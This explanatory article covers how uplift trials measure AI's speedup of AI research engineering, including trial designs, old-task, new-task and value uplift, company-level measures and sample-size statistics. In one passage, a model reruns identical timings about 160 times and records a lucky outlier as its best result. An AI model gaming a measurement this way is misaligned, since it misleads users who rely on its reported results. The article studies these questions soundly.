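# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research engineering, and what that means for AI progress

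## What an uplift trial measures and why AI research is a special case

An uplift trial measures how much AI tools help people by comparing the work they do with the tools to the work they do without them, or with a weaker tool. The result is a factor called the uplift, so an engineer with an uplift of 2x gets twice as much done. Researchers have run such trials in software development, legal work, customer service and biology. When the people in the trial build AI systems for a living, the result also bears on how much faster AI itself would improve if it sped up the engineers at an AI company.

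How much AI speeds up AI research matters because of a possible feedback loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems could find software improvements that make the next systems more capable, which could then find further improvements, while the institutions that have to respond keep working at their old speed. The paper also lists factors that might slow the loop, including shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work.

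Published estimates of the speedup vary widely. In a trial by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, according to the abstract quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. (Taking 1.19 times as long means an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x.) Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, polled 130 of its research staff a year later. *When AI builds itself* reports that their median answer was that they produced around four times as much with AI as without it. Neither figure measures how fast AI improves. The two also come from different tools, people and years, and METR timed the work while Anthropic asked for opinions.

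### Comparing work with and without AI

Suppose an engineer finishes a task in eight hours with an AI assistant. Whether the assistant helped depends on how long she would have needed without it, which statisticians call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because she does the task only once. Comparing her with a colleague who avoids AI can mislead, since people who take up new tools early may be quicker engineers to begin with. Her own tasks done without AI are also a poor comparison if she chooses when to use it, because she will use it where she expects it to do well. Comparing this year with last year mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed, such as new hires and extra chips.

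In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign AI access to people or to tasks. With enough assignments, fast and slow engineers, and easy and hard tasks, are split about evenly between the two groups, so any difference between the group averages is due to the AI or to chance. If tasks average ten hours without AI (the control condition) and eight hours with it, the uplift is 10/8, or 1.25x. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials on AI. They use the established name, "human uplift study", but call it a misnomer because some of the studies find no uplift.

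An uplift trial has to define "without AI," because people in the control condition always have some technology and uplift is relative to it. One of the experts pointed out that programmers had autocomplete in their editors before they had Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. An engineer's uplift over a plain text editor will differ from her uplift over last year's model, so a figure is hard to use if nobody states the comparison. A control condition with no AI at all is also becoming hard to arrange. In a February update on its developer trials, METR (2026) reported that a growing share of developers would not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. The people who expect the most from the tools therefore tend to stay out of the trial.

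A trial's estimate of uplift would have been slightly different with another sample of tasks and participants, so researchers report a confidence interval around it. If the same study were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. An uplift of 1x means no effect, so an interval that includes 1x is compatible with AI making no difference. It doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the interval includes other values too. For example, an estimate of 1.3x with an interval of 0.9x to 1.9x is also compatible with a small slowdown or a near-doubling. More tasks and more participants would narrow the interval.

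METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates acceleration from a trend rather than a trial. METR compared how fast the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with their earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the result as 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. The whole interval is above 1x, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives METR's range across different analyses as 1.1x to 2.9x. Nobody randomly assigned AI access within Anthropic, so the interval around the trend cannot show how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80%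 of the current acceleration is a tentative judgement.

### What research engineers do all week

Suppose a research engineer wants to know whether a new way of filtering training text produces a better model. She writes the filter, connects it to the training code and builds a dataset with it. The first small run crashes, and she spends an afternoon finding out why. Once it works, she starts a larger run across many machines, watches it for problems and waits for it to finish. She then plots the results against earlier runs and takes the plots to a meeting, where the team decides whether the idea deserves a bigger test. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into similar stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes coding and debugging), running them and analysing the results.

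Some of the debugging is extremely tedious. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging flag. Estimates of how much of their time researchers spend coding are uncertain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, puts coding at half of a researcher's time before AI, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, but he stresses that he is unsure.

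Research engineering means building, running, debugging and optimising AI experiments and training code. Research judgement means choosing which question to study and which experiment to run, interpreting the results, and deciding when to drop an approach. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its essay and reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals.

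A model can do sound engineering while showing poor research judgment. Anthropic gives an example in the April 2026 system card (the test report that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. A user asked the model to make some code run faster. At the end of that work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeat timings of identical code, and recorded an outlier as its new best. It wrote in its notes, "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". There was little wrong with the engineering, since the code ran and the timings were real, but a competent researcher would have stopped.

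In practice, engineering and judgement overlap, because finding the cause of a crash takes hypotheses too. The distinction still matters for trials, because researchers who give participants ready-made tasks have already chosen what to work on. They therefore measure uplift on engineering and learn little about judgement.

Waiting for runs also sets this work apart from ordinary programming. A web developer is nearly done when the code passes its tests, but a research engineer still has to run the experiment, which takes just as long if the code was written in an hour instead of a day. Experiments also need expensive computing power. This experiment compute is used to test research ideas, as distinct from the final training of a model for release. In a July 2026 note on measuring how well AI agents optimise code, METR points out that researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on compute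 before they can see accurately how a pretraining method performs on a frontier model (pretraining is the long first phase of a model's training).

### From a faster task to faster AI progress

Four quantities link a coding assistant to the pace of AI, and a gain can shrink at each of them.

1. Time per task: the engineer gives back some of the time she saves, because she has to write instructions, wait for the output and check it.
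2. Output per researcher: coding is only part of the job, and people spend some of the freed hours on work that is worth less.
3. Algorithmic progress, which is improvement in what AI systems achieve with a given amount of computing power: researchers have to test their extra ideas on a supply of experiment compute that does not grow because they type faster.
4. Overall AI progress, which is the growth of capability from better algorithms and more training compute together: the contribution from training compute depends on chips, electricity and money, and faster engineers do not produce those.

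An engineer can correctly report that AI has doubled her coding speed even if overall AI progress has sped up much less. Suppose she codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week. Doubling her coding speed cuts the time for the same work to 30 hours, an uplift of 1.33x. Suppose also that her team's experiments have to wait for chips, so algorithmic progress is only 1.2 times as fast. If better algorithms supply half of overall progress and the half from compute is unchanged, AI improves 1.1 times as fast as before.

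In a February 2026 analysis of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, METR (2026) warned that people who finish their AI-assisted tasks ten times faster probably do not create ten times as much value. One reason is that AI changes which tasks people take on. Introducing a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. AI may enormously speed up building the dashboard, but the dashboard may add little value to her research.

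In its system card, Anthropic says it expects that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling headcount or hourly productivity, given diminishing returns to research effort and with other factors held constant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to keep the current pace. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab could speed up its staff every year without progress accelerating.

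The overall gain can also be larger than the speedup on individual tasks. An engineer who runs several AI agents at once may get much more done in a week without finishing any single task sooner. Kwa notes that his estimate assumes AI helps only with code, and that it would rise if AI also sped up the rest of the job.

When an AI lab works faster, it produces a better model that its engineers then use in their own work, whereas an accountant who works faster does not improve the spreadsheet. An uplift figure therefore goes out of date quickly, and a trial that runs for several months may end up having measured a tool that few people still use.

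Outsiders also have trouble getting the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that the most informative data, such as internal productivity metrics and logs of code changes, belong to the labs. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic, it disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some figures are starting to come out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much of the company's research and development is done by AI and how the company allocates its compute.

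### Why benchmark scores do not answer the question

Benchmarks are much easier to run than trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers usually run an AI on it alone. Anthropic repeats one such test with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Someone has already chosen the goal, written the checks and removed the rest of the work. Chan and colleagues list features of real research that such tests mostly lack, including ambiguous objectives, longer stretches of work, coordination across projects and messier feedback.

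A more basic problem is that no person takes part in a benchmark, so the score doesn't measure how long an engineer needs to explain a task to the AI or how much of the answer she has to redo. A benchmark can therefore understate or overstate how much time AI saves. An AI that fails a task alone may still save an expert hours because she supplies the context it lacked, while one that passes may save no time if checking its work takes as long as doing it. In its July note, METR reasons that people who use AI sensibly should outperform both unaided people and the AI alone, but adds that there is evidence of people doing worse with AI than without it.

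Claude Mythos Preview shows how far a model's test scores can diverge from a judgement of its usefulness. It cleared nearly all the thresholds in Anthropic's suite of automated research tasks, many of them based on the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer provide evidence that a model fell short. Yet after using the model extensively in daily work, the company judged that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The suite had helped rule out large speedups, since a model that cannot do such tasks at all is unlikely to speed up research much, but it was never designed to measure the size of a speedup.

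An uplift trial is slow and hard to repeat because it needs human participants. Researchers can run an old benchmark on each new model, but one expert told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a trial means recruiting a new group of participants. Another said that going back to the same group six months later would not give a clean comparison, because people would have grown more familiar with the tools.

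## Deciding which kind of speedup to measure

Researchers must define "twice as productive" before they run a trial. An engineer might mean that she finishes her usual work in half the time, that last week's work would have taken her two weeks without AI, or that her work is now worth twice as much to her team. These measures can give different numbers for the same engineer in the same week, because AI changes which tasks she chooses to do.

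### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In a May 2026 note, METR names each of these meanings. A person's old tasks are what she did on a typical day before AI was available. Her new tasks are what she does on a typical day now that she has AI, including anything she still does by hand.

- **Old-task uplift** is the time her old tasks take without AI, divided by the time the same tasks take with it.
- **New-task uplift** is the time her new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
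- **Value uplift** is the value of what she produces with AI, divided by the value of what she produced without it, when she can rearrange her time as she likes.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write the same definitions as formulas. Let x₀ and x₁ be the number of each task she does before and after AI arrives, t₀ and t₁ the hours each one takes without and with AI, and u the value of a set of tasks. With Σ adding up over all her tasks:

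old-task uplift = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

new-task uplift = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁

value uplift = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

In METR's example, a software engineer spends her eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review). Each document or pull request takes her an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

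Her old tasks took eight hours. With AI they would take six (four for the documents and two for the pull requests), so her old-task uplift is 8/6, or 1.33x (a gain of 33%). Her new tasks take eight hours and would take twelve without AI, so her new-task uplift is 12/8, or 1.5x (50%). Calculating value uplift requires an assumption about what her output is worth. METR supposes that its value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. Her value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a value uplift of 1.41x (41%).

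The three numbers are close together because AI only modestly changed how long a pull request takes. In METR's second case, a pull request takes five hours without AI, and the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request in a day. AI cuts a pull request to one hour, so she produces four of each. Her old tasks would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.67x (67%). Her new tasks would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3x (200%). Value uplift is 2.24x (124%). If she reported only her coding speedup, she would report 5x.

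### Why value uplift lies in between

In the first case, the engineer could use AI to finish her old tasks in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix, ending the day with 1.33 times as much of everything. If she chooses to do something else, it must be worth at least as much to her, so value uplift is at least 1.33x. Without AI, she could have finished only two thirds of her new tasks in eight hours. She could have chosen that mix but chose four and four instead, so her old output must have been worth at least two thirds of her new output. Value uplift therefore cannot exceed 1.5x.

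METR points out that economists have long used the same result for the cost of living, with prices in place of hours. They credit it to Konüs, who published it in 1924.

The gaps between the measures depend on how easily one kind of work can replace another. If every pull request needed exactly one document, the engineer would have no reason to change her mix of tasks when AI saved her time. She would write 5.33 of each with AI, and all three measures would be 1.33x.

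The argument assumes that doing 1.33 times as much of everything is worth 1.33 times as much. It also assumes that the engineer spends her time as well as she can and knows how much AI helps with each task. People often don't know how much AI helps. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Suppose the engineer wrongly thinks AI is good at documents and moves two hours from pull requests to documents. She ends the day with six documents and four pull requests. Her new-task uplift is then 10/8, or 1.25x, and her value uplift is 1.22x, both below her old-task uplift of 1.33x.

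METR lists other reasons why the order might reverse in practice. Someone may work slowly for a month while she learns to use AI agents because she expects the skill to help her later, and no employer can perfectly reward people for using their time well. There is also no standard way of dividing work into tasks.

Which kind of speedup a trial measures depends on the tasks participants bring to it. It measures old-task uplift if engineers list the tasks they would do if AI did not exist, and new-task uplift if they list the tasks they do now. METR thinks the tasks in its 2025 developer trials were probably somewhere between the two, which makes the results harder to interpret.

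### Tasks people do only because AI made them cheap

New-task uplift is most misleading when AI makes a task so quick that people start doing it when they hadn't before. METR calls this a "Cadillac task" if the person does it only because it has become quick and it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building apps for himself with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him compared with the effort.

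Kwa has seen similar things at METR, where people have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

Suppose a dashboard would take a researcher 25 hours to build by hand but takes one hour with AI, and is worth as much as two hours of her other work. Old-task uplift excludes the dashboard, because she would never have built it without AI. New-task uplift counts it as 24 hours saved. Her actual gain is one hour, because she spent one hour to get two hours' worth of value.

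A few such tasks can greatly raise a week's average uplift. In its survey report, METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of her working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up her other 36 hours of work, her new-task uplift is (36 + 120)/40, or 3.9x. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common, and think this may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

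Still, work that AI makes quick has some value. Kwa argues that a sensible person would spend an hour on a dashboard only if it were worth at least an hour of her ordinary work. If AI makes the dashboard 25 times faster to build, each hour it would have taken by hand is therefore worth at least 1/25 of an ordinary hour. This minimum is very low, and it doesn't hold if she builds dashboards because she enjoys it.

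In April 2026, Claude did clearly useful work at Anthropic that people would not otherwise have done. It made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's other work.

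The wording of Anthropic's poll of its research staff, which had a median answer of 4x, matters for the same reason. Anthropic says the question covered "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". If staff took that literally, 4x is an old-task uplift and their value uplift should be at least as high. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks instead, which would make 4x closer to an upper bound on value uplift than a lower bound. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower than 4x.

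### An estimate from Claude conversations

METR also uses the distinction to question an estimate of what AI could do for the US economy. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory took 100,000 conversations between people and Claude. They had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for each task without AI and how long the person had spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI and that AI cut the time by around 80%, a 5x speedup.

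To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. They then applied Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up many small efficiency gains, which weights the logarithm of each task's speedup by the task's original share of costs. In METR's summary of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of wages, so a fivefold speedup on those tasks gives a gain of 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory's own estimate is an extra 1.8% a year over ten years, which would double the rate at which US labour productivity has grown since 2019.

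METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, although one might expect it to be too low because it looks like an old-task uplift. Its weights come from work people did before AI, but the 5x speedup comes from things people chose to ask Claude, and each O*NET entry covers a wide range of work. One entry for translators includes legal documents, scientific works and news reports. Claude may well be five times faster at the paragraph someone pastes into a chat without being five times faster at everything else the translator does.

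Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a month writing documents. She spends one hour on routine memos, which AI helps her write five times faster, and nine hours on documents AI cannot help with. With AI, the same work takes 9.2 hours, an uplift of 1.09x. If she fills the spare time with extra memos, she still spends ten hours a month writing, and each of her conversations with Claude shows a speedup of 5x. Applying 5x to all ten hours would greatly overstate her gain.

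Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge much of this. They say their method treats Claude's estimates as reliable averages for every instance of a task, and that people probably use Claude where they expect it to help most. They also note that a conversation doesn't show the time people spend checking and fixing the output afterwards. But they assumed no gain on tasks missing from their sample and no improvement in AI over the ten years, which would lower their estimate.

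Anthropic has since halved the estimate to account for tasks Claude fails at, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. METR's objection still applies, because the follow-up work also gives every task within an O*NET entry the same speedup. The objection also applies to studies of research engineers, such as METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which divides the same two time estimates for METR's own staff and so also measures uplift on new tasks.

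### Speedups for a whole company

A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI will improve needs a speedup figure for a company's whole staff. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several such figures that people might have in mind in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

Researcher uplift, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration, is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. At 4x, a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every employee work four times as fast without them, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Working four times as fast is much like having four times as many hours, so researcher uplift is in effect value uplift for a whole company.

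A commenter on the Redwood Research post objected that the comparison is imperfect, because sped-up people without AI would write less code than people working at normal speed with AI, and would spend more of their time on other work. That is true, but the two companies only have to make equally valuable progress, which they can do with different amounts of code.

Deciding what counts as AI assistance is harder. Greenblatt's earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, uses a similar definition. A reader pointed out that labs use existing models to generate and grade training data for new ones, so staff who worked twice as fast but had no models for this might not have been able to build today's reasoning models at all. By that measure, even a fairly weak model might already have been worth more than a doubling of speed. Greenblatt replied that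 he meant to count only work that employees might otherwise do. He also suggested a narrower definition covering only research engineering, which he thought uplift trials could measure in principle. The reader answered that this definition would miss a model that was mediocre at engineers' usual tasks but extremely good at mass-producing training environments.

Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the company would have to grow its staff to be as productive without AI as it is now, if the new staff had the same mix of skills and knowledge as the existing staff. In its 2026 survey, METR similarly asked individuals how many copies of them their team would have to hire.

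Doubling everyone's speed is worth more than doubling the headcount. An engineer who works twice as fast can do the work of two people and finish a sequence of steps in half the time. Two engineers have to divide the work and keep each other informed, and neither can start a step that depends on a result the other doesn't have yet. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory that brings in a huge number of engineers. The factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because the engineers have to find, install and test each improvement before the next round.

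One way to estimate the speedup from extra staff is to raise the increase in staff to a power below one. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a power of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees, so five times the staff gives 5^0.7, or about 3.1 times the speed. From 4,000 to 200,000 employees they use 0.3, so fifty times the staff gives only about 3.2 times the speed. They chose these values for a thought experiment and did not measure them. With these values, the choice of measure matters a lot. A researcher uplift of 2x would equal a parallel labour acceleration of 2.7x with the first power and about 10x with the second.

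Greenblatt's "current work acceleration" is how much slower the company would have been doing all of last week's work without AI. This is new-task uplift for a whole company, so Cadillac tasks inflate it in the same way.

These differences could change forecasts. In April 2026, Greenblatt roughly guessed that Anthropic's researcher uplift was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He wrote that if he came to believe the uplift was really 4x, his median estimate of the time until AI matches people at AI research and development would fall from five years to two and a half. The staff poll could not establish whether the uplift was that high, because Anthropic had not made clear which kind of productivity the poll covered.

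### Why "AI writes 90% of the code" does not mean 10x

The share of work that AI does is hard to convert into a speedup. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI writes 90% of the code on most of the company's teams and that teams are roughly ten times more productive. Writing only a tenth of the code would make people ten times as productive only if coding were their whole job, AI's code took no human time, and every extra line were as valuable as the old ones.

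Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them writing 1,000 lines of code. With AI, she still writes the hardest 500 lines by hand, which takes ten hours. She spends two hours directing AI to write the other 500, and eight hours having it write 4,000 lines of scripts and dashboards that she would never have written herself. AI now writes 90% of her code, and she produces five times as much code as before. Her old tasks now take 32 hours instead of 40, so her old-task uplift is 1.25x. Her new week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so her new-task uplift is 3x. Her value uplift should be between those two figures, and close to 1.25x if the scripts and dashboards are worth little.

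In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from late 2025, Greenblatt guessed that AI writing 90% of code would make engineers less than twice as productive. The share also depends heavily on what people count. He believed AI then wrote closer to half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, but probably nearer 90% if one-off scripts were included. By May 2026, Anthropic put AI's share of merged code above 80%.

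A reader of the post doubted that the gain could be so small. He argued that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so if AI wrote 90% of merged code and productivity less than doubled, quality must have collapsed. He would have been surprised by any gain under 4x. But code can work well even if nobody would have paid for it before. Greenblatt accepts that the share of merged code is somewhat useful as a signal, partly because it is easier to measure than the total speedup.

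Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports a more recent comparison from Anthropic's August risk report. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the merged code, and Anthropic judged that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. AI can therefore write most of a company's code without a comparably large change in the pace of its research. Researcher uplift could still be high, since research also depends on computing power.

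The share is more useful for questions about oversight. Chan and colleagues recommend separately tracking the pace of AI progress and the share of AI research that companies have automated. They worry, among other things, that people who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to notice errors.

Researcher uplift is the most relevant measure for forecasting AI progress, but a trial that times individual tasks cannot measure it directly. Old-task and new-task uplift are easier to measure, and they give a floor and a ceiling for value uplift if people use their time sensibly.

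| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner could an engineer finish the work she would have done anyway? | Old-task uplift | Leaves out gains from switching to different work |
| How much more does she contribute? | Value uplift | Value is hard to define and observe |
| How much longer would her current work take without AI? | New-task uplift (for a company, current work acceleration) | Cadillac tasks inflate it |
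| How much has AI added to a company's research labour? | Researcher uplift | Requires judgement about an imaginary company without AI |
| How many extra staff would be as useful as AI? | Parallel labour acceleration | Depends on how well people can divide the work |
| How much of the work do people still do themselves? | Share of work done by AI | Does not convert into a speedup |

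## Designing the trial

After choosing which kind of uplift to measure, researchers must decide what to assign at random, which tasks people will do, what to compare the AI with and what to measure. Most of these choices reduce one source of error but increase another. In its July note, METR (2026) calls comparing researchers with and without AI the ideal, but says such an experiment is very difficult to run accurately.

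### Assigning tasks, people, teams or weeks

The simplest approach is to have an engineer list her tasks, then flip a coin for each one to decide whether she may use AI on it. Because she does some tasks each way, differences in speed between engineers matter little, and a small group can produce a lot of data. METR used this design in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which covered 246 tasks from 16 developers.

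An engineer who submits a task to the trial knows that she may have to do it without AI. In METR's follow-up trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they held some tasks back for this reason (METR, 2026). The trial then lacks the tasks on which people expect AI to help most, so its estimate of the speedup is probably too low. Assigning AI use task by task also misses whatever people gain by reorganising their whole week around AI, because they keep switching between working with it and without it.

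Researchers can instead assign people rather than tasks, so that each participant uses AI for all of their work or none of it. Participants can then rearrange their work, which brings the trial closer to measuring value uplift. METR expects this design to reduce the problem of missing tasks but worsen that of missing people, since someone who dislikes doing half their work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more. The trial also has less statistical power, because differences between fast and slow engineers no longer cancel out.

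Colleagues also affect each other. An engineer with AI may write a script that a colleague without AI then uses, or send him an afternoon's worth of extra code to review. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to how far such effects spread. If teammates share code, the researchers should assign whole teams to work with or without AI. The measured effect of AI then correctly includes the time spent on extra reviewing. The drawback is that a company with 200 engineers may have only 20 teams to compare.

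A trial can also randomize periods, for example by letting a group use AI only in randomly chosen weeks. The same people then work both with and without AI, and they can plan each week as a whole. However, a training run that an engineer starts in an AI week may finish in the next week, and she may save her most tedious debugging until she has AI again. Longer periods reduce this carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare.

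For short, separate tasks, few designs are better than randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI, provided people submit every task they do. Research engineers share code and wait days for results, so for them it is usually better to randomize by team if the company is large enough.

### Real work or a fixed task

Participants can bring their own work, or the researchers can prepare a task for everyone. An engineer doing her own work knows the code and has to meet her project's usual standards. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code, commits (saved changes to the code) or pull requests. AI can raise all of these without making anyone more productive, because it may write longer code that does the same thing or lead people to split one change into several. Becker and colleagues had developers define each task before it was randomly assigned, which keeps its size the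 same in both conditions.

Real tasks vary a lot in difficulty, which adds noise. Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of at most two hours and had developers split longer ones. This helps collect enough data, but it would work poorly for research engineering, because one experiment can take days and an AI agent might do several of the pieces in a single run.

Giving everyone the same task keeps the difficulty equal and prevents participants from holding back tasks they want to use AI for, but it makes the trial less realistic. Becker and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which developers wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript, because little software work resembles that task and the models' training data probably included many similar servers. Each person can also do a given task only once without already knowing the answer, so researchers have to compare different people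 or prepare several tasks of similar difficulty.

The post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes having engineers do a set of about 50 tasks with every new model. At an hour per task, the cost would be roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as AI research. The time without AI would be an estimate, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. This design is cheap enough to repeat, but any error in the estimate causes a proportional error in the uplift. If the interpreter would actually take 40 hours, the estimated uplift would be twice the true one.

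An AI company could make the trial both realistic and repeatable by reusing its own past work. It could restore its code to how it looked before some change, then ask engineers who had not worked on that change to make it. It would have to keep later versions of the code away from the AI, which could otherwise look up the answer.

### No AI or an older model

Comparing work done with AI to work done without it measures the total uplift. In their control condition, Becker and colleagues banned generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but allowed search engines, some of which use AI internally. Engineers may be out of practice at working without AI, in which case the trial will overstate how much AI has added since they started using it.

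Researchers can instead compare a newer model with an older one. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody has to give up AI in this design, which should make recruiting easier and cheating less tempting. Researchers can also hide which model each person has, though some engineers may recognise it from its style.

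The drawback is that this comparison only measures how much the newer model adds over the older one. To get the newer model's total uplift, researchers have to multiply the speedups from two trials. If an old model gives a 1.5x speedup over no AI and a new one gives 1.4x over the old one, the new model gives 2.1x over no AI. This works only if the two trials had similar people and tasks, and the uncertainty grows with each trial in the chain.

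### Hours, quality or research results

When participants have defined their tasks in advance, the natural outcome to measure is the hours they spend on them. Researchers have to decide when to stop counting. Becker and colleagues included the time developers spent revising their code after a colleague had reviewed it, which averaged 15 minutes with AI allowed and nine without. Developers reported their own hours. On the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on self-reported hours and 25% based on the length of the recordings. People can apparently log their hours accurately even if they misjudge how much AI helps.

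A trial should record both hours of active work and elapsed time, because the two can differ greatly in research engineering. If an engineer spends two hours setting up a two-day run, an AI that halves her active time gets her the result only an hour sooner.

When a task has no natural end, such as making training code as fast as possible, researchers can give everyone the same number of hours and grade the results. The graders should not know who had AI, so Kelly and colleagues advise removing identifying details and shuffling the work. They also advise checking that graders agree with each other. Grades are harder to convert into an uplift, because a score of 80 instead of 70 doesn't mean someone was 1.14 times as productive. Researchers can instead ask how long the control group would have needed to reach the same score.

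When chips are scarce, the best outcome to measure may be the research result per unit of compute. Suppose each participant gets 100 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) to train the best small model she can. If the AI group reaches the control group's final result after 60 GPU-hours, AI has made the compute 1.67 times as productive. This measure also penalises an agent that launches pointless runs while its user is away, which counting the user's hours would not. It is the closest of these outcomes to algorithmic progress, but one lucky idea can decide the result, and methods that work best on a small budget may fail on a large one.

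Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to name a single primary outcome before the trial starts. Otherwise, researchers could measure several outcomes and report whichever looks best.

### Turning completion times into an uplift

Some tasks take minutes and others take days, so a few long tasks can dominate an average. Researchers therefore usually analyse the logarithm of completion time, which treats a task that shrinks from two hours to one like a task that shrinks from 20 hours to ten. Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

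log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is how long the task took. AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not. F is her forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is the variation in log time that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks with the same forecast where it wasn't.

The percentage change in completion time is e^β − 1, where e is about 2.718, and the uplift is 1/e^β. The 19% slowdown in the early-2025 trial corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 is 1.19. The ends of the confidence interval, 0.02 and 0.33, convert to 2% and 39% longer.

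A task that a developer expects to take six hours will probably take longer than one expected to take one hour, with or without AI. Including the forecast in the analysis removes much of this predictable variation. If forecasts explain half the variance in log time, the trial needs only half as many tasks. Developers must make their forecasts before the coin flip so that the result can't influence the forecasts.

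Comparing log times can mislead when AI makes completion times less predictable. Suppose every task takes four hours without AI, while with AI half take one hour and half take ten. The average log time with AI corresponds to about 3.2 hours, so the equation gives an uplift of 1.26x. But tasks now take 5.5 hours on average, so the engineer gets less done. Becker and colleagues also compared the plain average times and got a similar result to their main one. Any trial of agents that sometimes fail badly should also make this comparison.

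### How many tasks a trial needs

Suppose researchers split n tasks evenly between the two conditions, and let s be the spread (standard deviation) of log time that remains after accounting for the forecasts. Each group's average has a variance of s²/(n/2), so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4s²/n. The standard error of that difference, the typical size of the error due to chance, is therefore about 2s/√n.

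An effect usually counts as detected if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A trial has an 80% chance of producing such an estimate if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

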